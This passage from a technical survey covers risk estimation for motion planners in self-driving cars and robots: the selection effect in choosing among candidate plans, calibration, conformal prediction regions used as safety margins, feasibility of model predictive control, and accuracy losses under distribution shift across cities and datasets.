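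Regret also counts bad luck as error. A car that brakes for a pedestrian with a 10% chance of crossing will have some regret in the nine encounters out of ten where the pedestrian waits, even though braking was right. The formula also keeps h fixed, which assumes that the other agents would have behaved the same way if the planner had chosen a different plan.

### The selection effect

A planner that compares many plans can understate its risk even when its estimates are right on average. Suppose it has ten plans, each with a true collision risk of 2%, and independently estimates each plan's risk as 1% or 3% with equal chance. The average estimate is 2%, but the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, and the chance that at least one of the ten estimates is 1% is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. The planner therefore almost always reports a 1% risk for a plan whose true risk is 2%.

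Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If all options are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best-looking of three options is overrated by about 0.85 standard deviations, and the best-looking of thirty by about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), which studies planners that use learned world models, approximates the overrating as σ√(2 ln N) for N candidates whose errors have standard deviation σ. For the 128 candidate paths in Waymo's planner, this formula gives 3.1σ, though the exact figure is closer to 2.6σ.

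Real candidate paths overlap, so their errors are not independent. *Search or Scoring?* points out that an error shared by all candidates does not affect the choice between them. Such an error can still matter under a chance constraint, because it can make a plan that exceeds the risk limit appear to satisfy it.

The candidate plans that differ most from the rest are often ones that no human driver took. *SAFER* (2026), on planning for self-driving cars, argues that maximizing an estimated value makes the planner favor such candidates, since the model has no data to correct inflated estimates for them. It also proves that the resulting loss depends only on the errors for two candidates, the best one and the chosen one. The planner can therefore choose a bad plan even when the forecaster is accurate for almost every candidate.

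Drawing too few samples from a forecast can also make a plan unsafe. In *RAP* (2022), a planner used sampled futures to estimate its risk of hitting a pedestrian. With fewer than 16 samples, it underestimated the risk, put too much weight on keeping up its speed, and chose paths that came significantly closer to collision. *RAP* proposes a forecaster that deliberately oversamples dangerous futures. Drawing more samples also helps, but it doesn't correct errors in the forecaster itself.

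### Calibration across all compared plans

The selection effect disappears if the estimates are *jointly calibrated*. Write V₁, …, Vₙ for the estimated risks of the n plans and r₁, …, rₙ for the true ones. Joint calibration requires that, for every plan i,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r_i \mid V_1, \dots, V_n\,] = V_i$$

The planner chooses its plan from the estimates alone, so the estimates determine the choice, and the equation holds for the chosen plan as it does for any other. In the ten-plan example, the differences between the estimates are pure noise, so the only jointly calibrated estimate is 2% for every plan.

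Checking each plan's estimates separately is not enough. Suppose the risks of two plans, A and B, are each estimated at either 1% or 3%, independently of each other, and the true risks are as follows.

| Estimates for A and B | Share of scenes | True risk of either plan | Stated risk of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1% | 25% | 0% | 1% |
| One 1%, the other 3% | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Both 3% | 25% | 4% | 3% |
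| Average | | 2% | 1.5% |

The risk estimates for plans A and B both pass an ordinary calibration test. When the estimate for A is 1%, the true risk is 0% half the time and 2% half the time, so it averages 1%. When the estimate is 3%, the true risk averages 3%. The same is true for B. Yet the plans the planner chooses have an average estimated risk of 1.5% and an average true risk of 2%. The usual tests of forecasters establish even less, because they check predictions about one pedestrian or vehicle at a time, not the risks of plans.

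Smith and Winkler propose treating the estimates as noisy evidence and using Bayes' rule to combine them with a prior distribution of the true values before choosing an option. This lowers high estimates of value or, for a planner, raises low estimates of risk. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* object that the correction depends on the prior, and a good prior is hard to find for unusual maneuvers.

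Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, ask for less than joint calibration. Their *decision calibration* requires only that the average loss computed from the forecasts matches the real one for the actions actually chosen:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat{Y}, \delta(\hat{p}))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat{p}))\big]$$

Here δ is the rule that turns a forecast p̂ into an action, ℓ is the loss, Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the forecast, and Y is the real outcome. Zhao and colleagues proved that calibrating only the most likely outcome guarantees this for a narrow set of decisions, such as whether to name that outcome or abstain. Calibrating the whole distribution guarantees it for every decision, but the data needed grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. The requirement becomes feasible when the number of actions is limited. *High-Dimensional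 Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for sequential forecasts, and *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the idea to nonlinear losses, which include most collision costs.

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on image classification, including skin lesions. Their theory assumes that the loss depends only on the action and the outcome. In traffic, the loss also depends on the scene, since holding speed is harmless 50 m from a crossing pedestrian but can be fatal at 8 m. Like ordinary calibration, their guarantee holds only on average, so it does not rule out the school-gate error.

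Engineers can test whether a planner accurately estimates the risk of the paths it chooses. They have it choose a path in each recorded scene, group the chosen paths by the risk it predicted, and count how many in each group would have hit someone moving along their recorded track. The test assumes that people would have moved the same way if the car had driven differently.

### Accuracy on recordings and quality of driving

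Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much that assumption matters. They chose ten forecasters, from constant velocity to large neural networks, and trained the learned ones on traffic from the SUMMIT simulator. Two were too slow to use for driving. They tested each of the other eight in 50 SUMMIT scenarios per experiment, with simulated vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that reacted to the car. The car used one of two planners, either RVO, which was simple and ignored uncertainty, or DESPOT, which accounted for uncertainty and interaction.

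The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness. DESPOT rarely caused collisions, so safety was measured as the share of time steps in which the car stayed at least 1 m from everyone.

Forecasters' accuracy on recorded data had no significant correlation with the driving score. With the DESPOT planner, less accurate forecasters even tended to produce better driving. When Tran and colleagues instead measured each forecaster's error during its own closed-loop runs, lower error correlated with better driving. They calculate that this change removed 77% of the mismatch between accuracy and driving for RVO and 70% for DESPOT.

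Those shares imply that the correlation between error and driving score went from about 0 to −0.77 for RVO, and from about +0.65 to −0.51 for DESPOT. With eight forecasters, −0.51 could easily be due to chance. Counting only the best of several predicted paths closed 70% of the gap for RVO by itself, so the shares are not separate causes that add up to 100%. The main finding is still plausible, because a forecaster changes how the car drives and so changes what it has to forecast.

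Computing time explained much of what remained. The researchers ran the simulator in real time and at a tenth and a thirtieth of that speed. The slower speeds gave the DESPOT planner more time to compute.

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Score, real time | Score, 1/10 speed | Score, 1/30 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
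| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (transformer) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the simplest forecasters led to the best driving because they left the planner time to search. At a thirtieth of real-time speed, the recurrent network slightly outperformed constant velocity. These results come from small models on 2023 hardware, so they are weak evidence of which forecaster would perform best today, but every planner still has to divide its computing time between forecasting and search.

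*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares whole driving systems, using published results for 15 end-to-end planners on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a single 4-second path against recorded traffic, which does not react. Bench2Drive has the planner drive 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other agents do react. Its driving score combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other violations. Eight planners had complete results on both benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlation of each open-loop measure with the closed-loop driving score.

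| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path (seven planners, stricter scoring rules) | −0.36 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM's combined score | 0.90 |

Smaller distances are better, so the correlation of −0.36 has the expected sign, but with seven planners it is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The combined score had a much stronger correlation (p = 0.002). It multiplies the collision and drivable-area measures by a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress, so one crash reduces the whole score to zero. An open-loop test can apparently be useful if it measures the right things.

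Avoiding collisions still matters, despite the weak correlation. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision measure, so it barely separates them, and the driving score rewards finishing the route as well as safety. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving and penalties for going too slowly. Their data fit this explanation poorly, because two planners with less progress than SafeDrive beat it in closed loop, and the scoring rules for this comparison count speed violations separately.

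The study also ranks planners by their own paths, not by their forecasts of other agents, so it doesn't show whether a better forecast would have made any of them safer.

### Training and testing among simulated road users

Training in simulation can expose the consequences of a model's errors when recordings don't. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) trained a model this way to predict the ego car's own path. The car follows the most likely prediction, so the model acts as the planner. During training, the model drives the car in simulation for 2 seconds, predicts again from wherever the car ends up, and learns to steer back to the human driver's path. A second network makes some of the surrounding vehicles react, while the rest follow their recorded paths.

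The table shows the share of 6-second test runs that ended in a collision, on the nuScenes dataset and at a busy intersection in Frankfurt. In each pair, the first figure is for a model trained only on recordings and the second for one also trained in simulation.

| Time between replans | nuScenes | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s (no replanning) | 2.98% → 2.91% | 1.43% → 1.31% |
| 2 s | 2.49% → 2.18% | 3.19% → 1.33% |
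| 1 s | 2.74% → 2.00% | 10.13% → 2.08% |
| 0.5 s | 3.95% → 3.10% | 14.04% → 5.81% |

The largest relative reductions were 27.0% and 79.5%, both with replanning every second. For the model trained only on recordings, frequent replanning multiplied collisions in Frankfurt almost tenfold, even though it should correct errors. Each new prediction started from a position that the model's earlier errors had produced and that no human driver had been in.

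Most of the gain came without simulating other agents' reactions. On nuScenes with a replan every second, training in a simulation where other agents followed their recorded paths cut collisions from 2.74% to 2.24%. The rate was 2.10% when all of them reacted and 2.00% with a half-and-half mixture, but these last two reductions are no larger than the variation between runs. With a replan every half second, training with fully reactive agents led to more collisions than training with recorded ones (3.35% against 3.08%). Yadav and Meisen suspect that their simulated drivers drift or become passive after several seconds, which would give the model less practice with assertive traffic.

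The simulated road users are a learned forecaster with the same design as the model in training, fitted to the same recordings, so they can share its errors. If those recordings contain no pedestrian who steps out when a car slows down, neither the planner nor its simulated pedestrians will learn that this happens. If the simulated drivers yield too readily, the planner learns to push in and scores well for it when tested in the same simulator.

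Yadav and Meisen tested on recorded traffic so that the simulator's errors could not affect the result. But recorded traffic never reacts, so the tests cannot show whether the model handles real reactions any better. Tran and colleagues face a related problem, because their forecasters were trained on SUMMIT's simulated traffic and then used to drive in it.

Simulated drivers can behave very differently from real ones. Before further training, Nakamura and colleagues' forecaster had an average error of more than 0.6 on recordings from the simulator they used, compared with 0.37 on real traffic. Some of their high-regret scenes may therefore reflect unrealistic behavior by simulated drivers rather than situations a real car would meet. Testing in a second simulator, built from different data or hand-written rules, would reveal errors specific to the first, but finding errors common to both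 would require driving among real people.

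## Conformal prediction: regions that contain the true path at a chosen rate

A planner can use a poorly calibrated forecaster safely if engineers know how large its errors tend to be. Conformal prediction measures those errors on encounters held back from training, then draws a prediction region large enough to contain the true path in all but a chosen share α of those encounters. It uses only the forecaster's outputs and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution.

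### The method

1. Divide the recorded encounters into a training set and N held-out encounters, and train the forecaster on the training set only.

2. Give each held-out encounter i a *nonconformity score*, a number that is higher the worse the forecast was. A common choice is the largest distance between the forecast path Ŷ and the true path Y at any time step:

$$S_i = \max_{t} \lVert Y_t^{(i)} - \hat{Y}_t^{(i)} \rVert$$

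3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest. The radius q is the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.

4. In a new encounter, draw a circle of radius q around each forecast position. Over time, the circles form a tube around the forecast path.

With N = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the radius is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 1.2 m, the tube extends 1.2 m from the forecast position at every time step.

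This is *split* conformal prediction. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also describes a "full" version that needs no split but requires retraining the forecaster for every possible outcome.

### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes only that the new encounter and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent encounters from the same streets satisfy this assumption.

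Let S₀ be the score of the new encounter, and suppose there are no ties. By exchangeability, S₀ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N+1 among the N+1 scores. It is at most q exactly when it is one of the k smallest, so

$$P(S_0 \le q) = \frac{k}{N+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

S₀ is the largest error in the encounter, so if S₀ ≤ q, the true path stays inside the tube throughout. In the example, this happens with probability exactly 90/100. Rounding k up can raise the coverage above the target, but by less than 1/(N+1).

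The forecaster's quality affects only the width of the tube. Even a forecaster that predicts every pedestrian will stand still gets 90% coverage, though its tube may be several meters wide.

### From a radius to a safety distance

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, combined these regions with *model predictive control* (MPC), a planning loop that solves an optimization problem in each cycle. If the ego agent and the pedestrian touch at distance r, the radius enters the problem as a wider safety distance:

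$$\lVert x_t - \hat{Y}_t \rVert \ge r + q \quad \text{for every } t$$

If the car stays at least r + q from the forecast position and the pedestrian is within q of that position, the triangle inequality guarantees that the two are at least r apart. With r = 1 m and q = 1.2 m, the car has to stay at least 2.2 m from every forecast position. Planners still use much the same idea. The planner in *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), for a robot that balances on a ball, enlarges the ellipse around each obstacle by a conformal radius at every step of the horizon.

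The tube also removes the selection effect, as long as pedestrians do not react to the plan and the designers fix α in advance. Whether pedestrians stay inside the tube then does not depend on which path the planner picks. If they do, every path that stays far enough from the tube is safe, so comparing 128 candidates is no riskier than comparing two.

Forecasts with several modes need a different score, such as the distance to the nearest listed path, and a tube around each path. For a pedestrian at the kerb, the region then includes both "waits" and "crosses", so the car has to slow down whether the forecast gives a 10% or a 0.1% chance of crossing. Engineers can avoid this by dropping unlikely modes, but they then have to compute the held-out scores from the shortened lists too.

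### Covering every time step and every agent

Forecast errors grow with time, so when a single radius is based on the largest error, errors in the last second largely determine it. The tube is then needlessly wide during the first second.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues instead compute a separate radius for each of the T time steps. The chance that at least one region misses the true position is at most the sum of the separate chances (Boole's inequality), so each step gets a miss rate of α/T. The regions can start narrow and widen with time, but each radius is a higher quantile of the error distribution. The sum also overstates the risk, because a pedestrian who is outside the region at step 10 is usually still outside at step 11, and the sum counts both misses.

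Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, get regions that widen with time without splitting α. They divide each error by a typical error σ for that time step and score the maximum:

$$S_i = \max_t \frac{\lVert Y_t^{(i)} - \hat{Y}_t^{(i)} \rVert}{\sigma_t}, \qquad \text{radius at step } t = q\,\sigma_t$$

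They set σ to the largest error in the training data at that step. Their maximum also includes every time the forecaster issues a new forecast, so the guarantee covers all forecasts in the run at once.

They compared the two approaches on 1,000 simulated trajectories with a target of 90%. Their regions contained 973 trajectories, and the regions with α split across time steps contained 984. They conclude that their regions are tighter. But the theory predicts about 90% coverage for a single maximum score, and with their 610 held-out trajectories, chance would explain a deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points. Either the test trajectories were easier than the held-out ones, or the count of 973 leaves out some of the regions.

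With several agents, engineers can again either score the largest error of any agent in the scene or split α further. Splitting requires much more data, because the radius is finite only if k ≤ N, which means N ≥ 1/α − 1. The table shows the difference for a total miss rate of 5%, 30 time steps and 40 agents.

| Method | Miss rate per region | Held-out scenes needed |
|---|---|---|
| One maximum over all steps and agents | 1/20 | 19 |
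| Split over steps, maximum over agents | 1/600 | 599 |
| Split over steps and agents | 1/24,000 | 23,999 |

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a planner for robots in crowds, uses a third score, the square root of the sum of all pedestrians' squared errors. This score is more cautious than the maximum. If 12 pedestrians each deviate from their forecasts by the same distance, the score is √12 ≈ 3.5 times that distance, and the planner keeps that much extra space from each of them.

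### Tests in simulation

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues first tested their planner on a robot among three simulated pedestrians. They used 2,000 trajectories for training, 2,000 as held-out data and 500 for testing. The target was 95% coverage over 20 time steps of an eighth of a second each. The regions drawn at the start contained the pedestrians throughout in 498 of the 500 tests, or 99.6%. Splitting α across time steps probably explains much of the excess over the target. Replanning at every step instead of following the initial plan lowered the average value of the objective, which penalized high speeds, from 414 to 367.

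The second test put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in the CARLA driving simulator. Each run lasted 30 seconds, and the car planned twice per second. It broke the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs. The one-step-ahead regions contained the pedestrians' true positions in 99.985% of cases, above the guaranteed 99.83%.

This is a good result, but the test did not meet the theorem's conditions. Because the researchers had only 1,500 held-out trajectories, they split the 5% over 30 steps although each run had 60, so the bound for a whole run is 10%. For each number of steps ahead, they used the smallest radius found at any time in the run. They also let the planner violate the distance constraint for a penalty, partly because the simulated car did not move exactly as the planner's model predicted.

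Two papers from 2025 apply the method to longer routes and denser scenes. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the held-out scores to assign a confidence to every place and time. The confidence is the share of scores smaller than the distance to the nearest forecast obstacle. Its first planner searches a grid for a fast route that stays above a minimum confidence, and saves computation by merging consecutive safe moments at each place into intervals. The second grows a tree of random moves and requires less confidence for moves further in the future.

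Confidence stayed high in a demonstration of the tree planner with three moving obstacles and a 50-step horizon. A baseline without conformal regions collided between steps 9 and 12. The paper gives no collision rates over repeated runs.

The risk bound for a whole route is the sum of the risks at each step. With 95% confidence at each of 50 steps, each step adds 5% and the bound is 250%, which guarantees nothing. Keeping the total risk to 5% would require 99.9% confidence at every step. Letting the planner choose its confidence level also brings back the selection effect. If it accepts 80% confidence mainly in dense scenes, where errors are larger than average, the true coverage there may be well below 80%.

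In *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, Yang, Lee and Han (2025) simulated a robot crossing a field of 40 moving obstacles, with a target miss rate of 5% and 500 runs per setting. The robot had two learned forecasters, one accurate and one fast. The mixed planner used the accurate one for obstacles with a high estimated collision risk and the fast one for the rest. When time ran out, each planner skipped the forecasts for the least risky obstacles. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision, followed by the average number of steps in those runs.

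| Forecasting time per cycle | Accurate only | Fast only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 71.0%, 120 steps | 93.8%, 193 steps | 93.0%, 167 steps |
| 45 ms | 94.2%, 164 steps | 94.4%, 193 steps | 96.0%, 174 steps |
| 60 ms | 97.4%, 170 steps | 95.8%, 195 steps | 97.0%, 175 steps |

At 60 ms, the fast forecaster's larger radii made routes 15% longer than the accurate forecaster's and sometimes left the planner with no solution. The figure of 120 steps is misleadingly low because only the easier runs succeeded at that setting.

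The guarantee behind the 5% target covers a single planning cycle and only the obstacles that received a forecast. Success rates are measured over whole runs, which take about 170 cycles and can also fail because the robot gets stuck, so the rates near 95% do not confirm that the target was met.

### What the guarantee averages over

Suppose 5% of encounters take place at school gates, where pedestrians are hard to predict. A tube that contains the true path in 20% of those encounters and 93.7% of the others meets the guarantee, because its average coverage is 90%. The guarantee applies only to this average, called *marginal* coverage, and not to *conditional* coverage, which would mean 90% in each situation. No method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible situation without further assumptions, since the errors in a situation missing from the held-out data could be of any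 size.

Group-wise calibration gives a partial solution. Engineers sort the school-gate scores separately to set a radius for school gates, and the same proof then applies within that group. They have to define the groups in advance, and the car has to detect which group its current situation belongs to. Each group also needs enough data. With 500 held-out school-gate encounters, the lowest miss rate that a finite radius can guarantee is 1/501, or about 0.2%.

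Adaptive scores, which don't require fixed groups, divide each error by the forecaster's uncertainty estimate for that scene, so the tube is wider where the estimate is higher. Marginal coverage holds even if these estimates are poor, but coverage at the school gate improves only if the estimated uncertainty is higher there.

The guarantee also averages over possible sets of held-out data, but a company usually calibrates once and then drives with the resulting radius. According to the survey by Lindemann and colleagues, the true coverage across such sets follows a beta distribution that is centered close to 1 − α and narrows as N grows. For N = 99 and α = 0.1, there is a 6% chance that the tube will contain fewer than 85% of future paths.

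To guard against an unlucky set, engineers can take the radius from a higher quantile of the scores, at the level

$$1-\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

The coverage is then at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of held-out data. For α = 10% and β = 1%, this requires about 250 held-out encounters instead of 9. With 1,000 encounters, the radius comes from the 94.8% quantile instead of the 90% quantile.

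### How much data a small miss rate needs

A 10% miss rate is far too high for a car. A miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 held-out encounters, by the formula N ≥ 1/α − 1. With that many, the radius is the largest error among them, and there is still a 37% chance that the true miss rate exceeds one in a million. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 million encounters.

Large companies have recordings on this scale, but these contain fewer independent encounters than examples. Waymo's training examples average one for every 3 seconds of driving, but each spans 16 seconds, so many overlap. Several clips of the same pedestrian are not exchangeable with a new encounter and add little information. A million encounters of all kinds may also include very few at a school gate in the dark.

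When engineers update the forecaster, they can reuse the held-out recordings by running the new version on them and computing new scores. But they can't train on those recordings, even though rare encounters are valuable for training.

All of this assumes that future encounters resemble the recorded ones and that people do not react to the plan. As Wang et al. (2026) point out, a pedestrian's reaction to a changed plan can invalidate that plan.

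### From leaving the tube to a collision

A car that follows its plan exactly can hit the pedestrian only if the pedestrian leaves the tube, so the collision risk is at most α. But most departures from the tube may be harmless, such as when the pedestrian turns away from the road. The true risk can therefore be far below α, while the car leaves more space than it needs. In a crowd, leaving too much space can bring a robot to a halt, which Shen and colleagues call the freezing robot problem.

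Shin, Lee and Yang (2025), in *Egocentric Conformal Prediction for Safe and Efficient Navigation in Dynamic Cluttered Environments*, propose a method that responds only to errors that threaten safety. One score with this property is the largest loss of clearance compared with the forecast:

$$\max_t \big( \lVert x_t - \hat{Y}_t \rVert - \lVert x_t - Y_t \rVert \big)$$

The score is positive only if the pedestrian comes closer to the ego agent than the forecast implied. It depends on the ego agent's path x, so if the planner uses the new radius to choose different paths, the held-out scores no longer describe the errors relevant to those paths.

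Replanning widens the gap between the bound and the real risk. The loop draws 30 tubes before the car reaches the pedestrian at the kerb. Adding up their 10% miss rates gives a bound of 300% on the chance that at least one tube fails, even though many of the failures would coincide because successive forecasts are similar.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues avoid this by counting only the step the ego agent executes. Their theorem for closed-loop driving gives each one-step-ahead region a miss rate of α/T, so the chance of breaking the safety distance at any time in the run is at most α.

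The theorem assumes that at every step the planner finds a path that meets the constraint, which leaves out much of the danger. Suppose the pedestrian steps out when the car is 8 m away and needs 10 m to stop. Even a forecast that the pedestrian will stand still is off by only 14 cm after 0.1 seconds, so the one-step-ahead regions may well all contain the pedestrian's true position. But soon no path meets the constraint, so the theorem no longer applies by the time the car hits the pedestrian.

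### When no path satisfies the constraint

A planner is *recursively feasible* if a solution at the start guarantees one at every later step. Stamouli and colleagues showed in a simulated run that the earlier planner lacks this property. Its prediction regions left the robot's goal free at step 0 but covered it at step 2, so the planning problem had no solution.

Their own planner keeps all earlier regions for each future moment. With probability 1 − α, all of these regions contain the pedestrian's true position, so the robot only has to avoid the area where the regions for that moment overlap. A new region can only shrink this area, so the rest of the previous plan remains allowed. This proves recursive feasibility for a task with a fixed end time.

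The same rule can remove the constraint on the car when the forecast fails. Suppose the early regions end at the kerb, and the pedestrian then steps into the road. The new regions lie in the road and may not overlap with the old ones. An empty overlap places no limit on the car, even though this is when it most needs to brake. The theorem allows this because such cases belong to the share α, but a real vehicle would need a separate emergency rule.

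*Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) proves a similar result for linear systems with random disturbances. The proof also reuses the previous plan, shifted by one step, and adds a final move that keeps the system in a safe set.

Guo and colleagues stop treating the regions as hard constraints. Their planner penalizes paths that come close to a region, then checks the resulting path against the regions. If the path fails the check, the planner tries a set of backup moves such as slowing down or turning while braking, and as a last resort it simply brakes. The average rate of safety-distance violations over T steps then satisfies

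$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k} V_k \le \alpha + r_T + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k} (B_k + N_k)$$

V_k is 1 if the robot breaks the safety distance at step k. B_k is 1 if the sensors miss a relevant pedestrian, and N_k is 1 if no move passes the check. The term r_T comes from how the planner adjusts its radii while driving, and it shrinks to zero over time.

This bound is more realistic than one that assumes a solution always exists, but it can be weak in a dense crowd, where N_k may often be 1. The reported results do not include how often N_k was 1.

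Hard constraints performed poorly in simulation. Guo and colleagues compared their planner with the one from *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning Among Dynamic Agents*, which also adjusts its radii while driving but enforces them as hard constraints. When the robot moved against a stream of eight pedestrians, the planner with hard constraints never reached the goal in time. Guo and colleagues' planner succeeded in nine of its ten runs, without a collision.

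In a separate comparison, with eight pedestrians walking in random directions, the new planner reached the goal in every run, while the planner with hard constraints reached it in 20%. However, the new planner collided in 20% of runs, compared with 10% for the other. These tests count a run as a success if the planner reaches the goal in time, even after a collision.

The final check raised the robot's average time only slightly, from 26.8 to 28.8 seconds, and increased its closest distance to a pedestrian from 0.52 to 0.56 m. A version with very high penalties, close to hard constraints, took 46.8 seconds and kept 0.65 m away.

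Learned planners can also take the uncertainty as an input and learn the trade-off during training. The robot in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* used this approach and reached a success rate of 96.93% in conditions like those it had trained in. Such a planner always outputs an action, but the coverage of the regions no longer bounds its collision risk.

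## Distribution shift: when deployment differs from the data

The conformal guarantee holds only if new encounters resemble the held-out ones. Suppose engineers calibrate a 90% tube on summer recordings, and then heavy snow blocks the sidewalks and pedestrians walk in the road. The tube may then contain far fewer than 90% of their paths, but the planner will still use it as if it contained 90%.

A shift can change how often each kind of scene s occurs, p(s), what people do in a given scene, p(y | s), or both. Engineers can detect a change in p(s) by looking at the scenes, but they can detect a change in p(y | s) only from the forecast errors.

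### Where shifts come from

New places and weather bring unfamiliar scenes, such as a street so narrow that one driver has to reverse to let another pass. New kinds of agent move in ways that are not in the data. Robotaxis have hit a pickup truck towed at an odd angle and an articulated bus, for example. Behavior can also change in familiar scenes. If a city legalizes crossing between intersections, more people will step off the same kerb. Perception errors can also corrupt the forecaster's inputs. For example, heavy rain can make a standing pedestrian's measured position jitter, so they seem to start walking.

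All of these shifts would occur whatever the ego agent did. The other kind occurs when people respond to a change in the ego agent's own behavior. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls these shifts "endogenous."

### Losses in new cities and datasets

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, split about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in four ways. For each split, they trained five forecasters and tested them on the held-out 15% of scenes. The table compares the results with those on familiar scenes. A forecast collision is a forecast path that comes within 0.25 m of another agent's true path.

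| Held-out scenes | Change in final error (minFDE) | Change in forecast collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Most relevant to safety | +11% | +26% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13% | −5% |
| Most background agents, with those agents removed | +21% | −22% |

Collisions probably fell so much in the last row because there were fewer agents left to hit. The unusual layouts were mostly long, straight roads, which should be easy. A simple forecaster without information about the map or other agents did 5% better on them, but the other four did 8% to 37% worse. Evidently, an unfamiliar scene can be harder to forecast even when it is simple.

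Navarro and colleagues attribute all these differences to the shift, but the safety-relevant scenes may also be harder for any forecaster. A fairer test compares two forecasters on the same scenes when only one of the forecasters was trained on scenes of that kind. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) allow this comparison in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, where they converted Waymo's dataset and Argoverse 2 to a common format and trained forecasters on each. The table gives the average error (ADE) of the most likely predicted path for one of these forecasters, a small model that describes paths as polynomials.

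| Trained on | Error on Waymo data | Error on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo data | 0.82 m | 1.46 m |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.14 m | 1.16 m |

The model trained on Waymo data did 78% worse on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo, while the one trained on Argoverse 2 did slightly better on Waymo than on its own dataset. This surprised Yao and colleagues, because Waymo's dataset is more than twice as large. They suggest that the converted Waymo scenes are easier to predict and contain less noise. Comparing the two models on the same test data supports this explanation. Each model did worse outside its own dataset than the model trained there, by 39% on Waymo and 26% on Argoverse 2. By this comparison, the model trained on the larger dataset did not transfer worse.

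QCNet, a much larger forecaster, lost more accuracy. When a QCNet trained on Waymo data was tested on Argoverse 2, its minADE over six paths rose by 102% to 0.70 m, compared with 0.40 m for a QCNet trained on Argoverse 2. Part of this gap may be because memory limits forced the researchers to simplify the Waymo scenes for QCNet.

*Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering all 552 ordered pairs of 24 datasets. Forecasters trained in cities transferred less well to highways than forecasters trained on highways did to cities. To try to predict these losses, the researchers trained a second network to map each scene to a point in a 32-dimensional space, fitted a Gaussian to each dataset's points, and measured how poorly one Gaussian approximates another (their KL divergence). This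 divergence had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the forecast error, compared with 0.62 for average speed alone.

A company entering a new city could use such a measure to choose its training data. For each test dataset, Westny and colleagues picked the training dataset with the lowest divergence, and the resulting error averaged 21% above that of the best available choice. Picking the largest dataset instead gave an error 243% above the best. However, the network computes each point from the map and the agents' past movements, so the divergence will not change if people start to behave differently in scenes that look the same.

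Even a little local data can help. *Beyond Features* (2025) compared forecasters trained on data from Stuttgart, from Sunnyvale, California, and from both. The Stuttgart forecaster beat the Sunnyvale one even in Sunnyvale, probably because it was trained on more data, but training on both gave the best results in each city. In *DeepUrban* (2026), adding drone recordings from Munich to the nuScenes training data reduced displacement errors on nuScenes by up to 44%.

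Simpler forecasters can predict better than more complex ones in new places. *TrajEvo* (2025) used a language model to evolve short, human-readable prediction rules on one group of pedestrian datasets. On an unseen dataset, the rules beat all three neural forecasters in the comparison.

Most of these studies measure distance errors, but the planner depends on coverage. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues' forecaster, for example, had almost twice the calibration error in unfamiliar scenes. Larger errors also make a conformal region miss more often. If the errors at one time step follow a two-dimensional bell curve and engineers set the region's radius for a miss rate of α, the miss rate rises to α^(1/c²) when all errors grow by a factor of c.

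| Intended miss rate | Errors 20% larger | Errors twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 56% |
| 1% | 4% | 32% |
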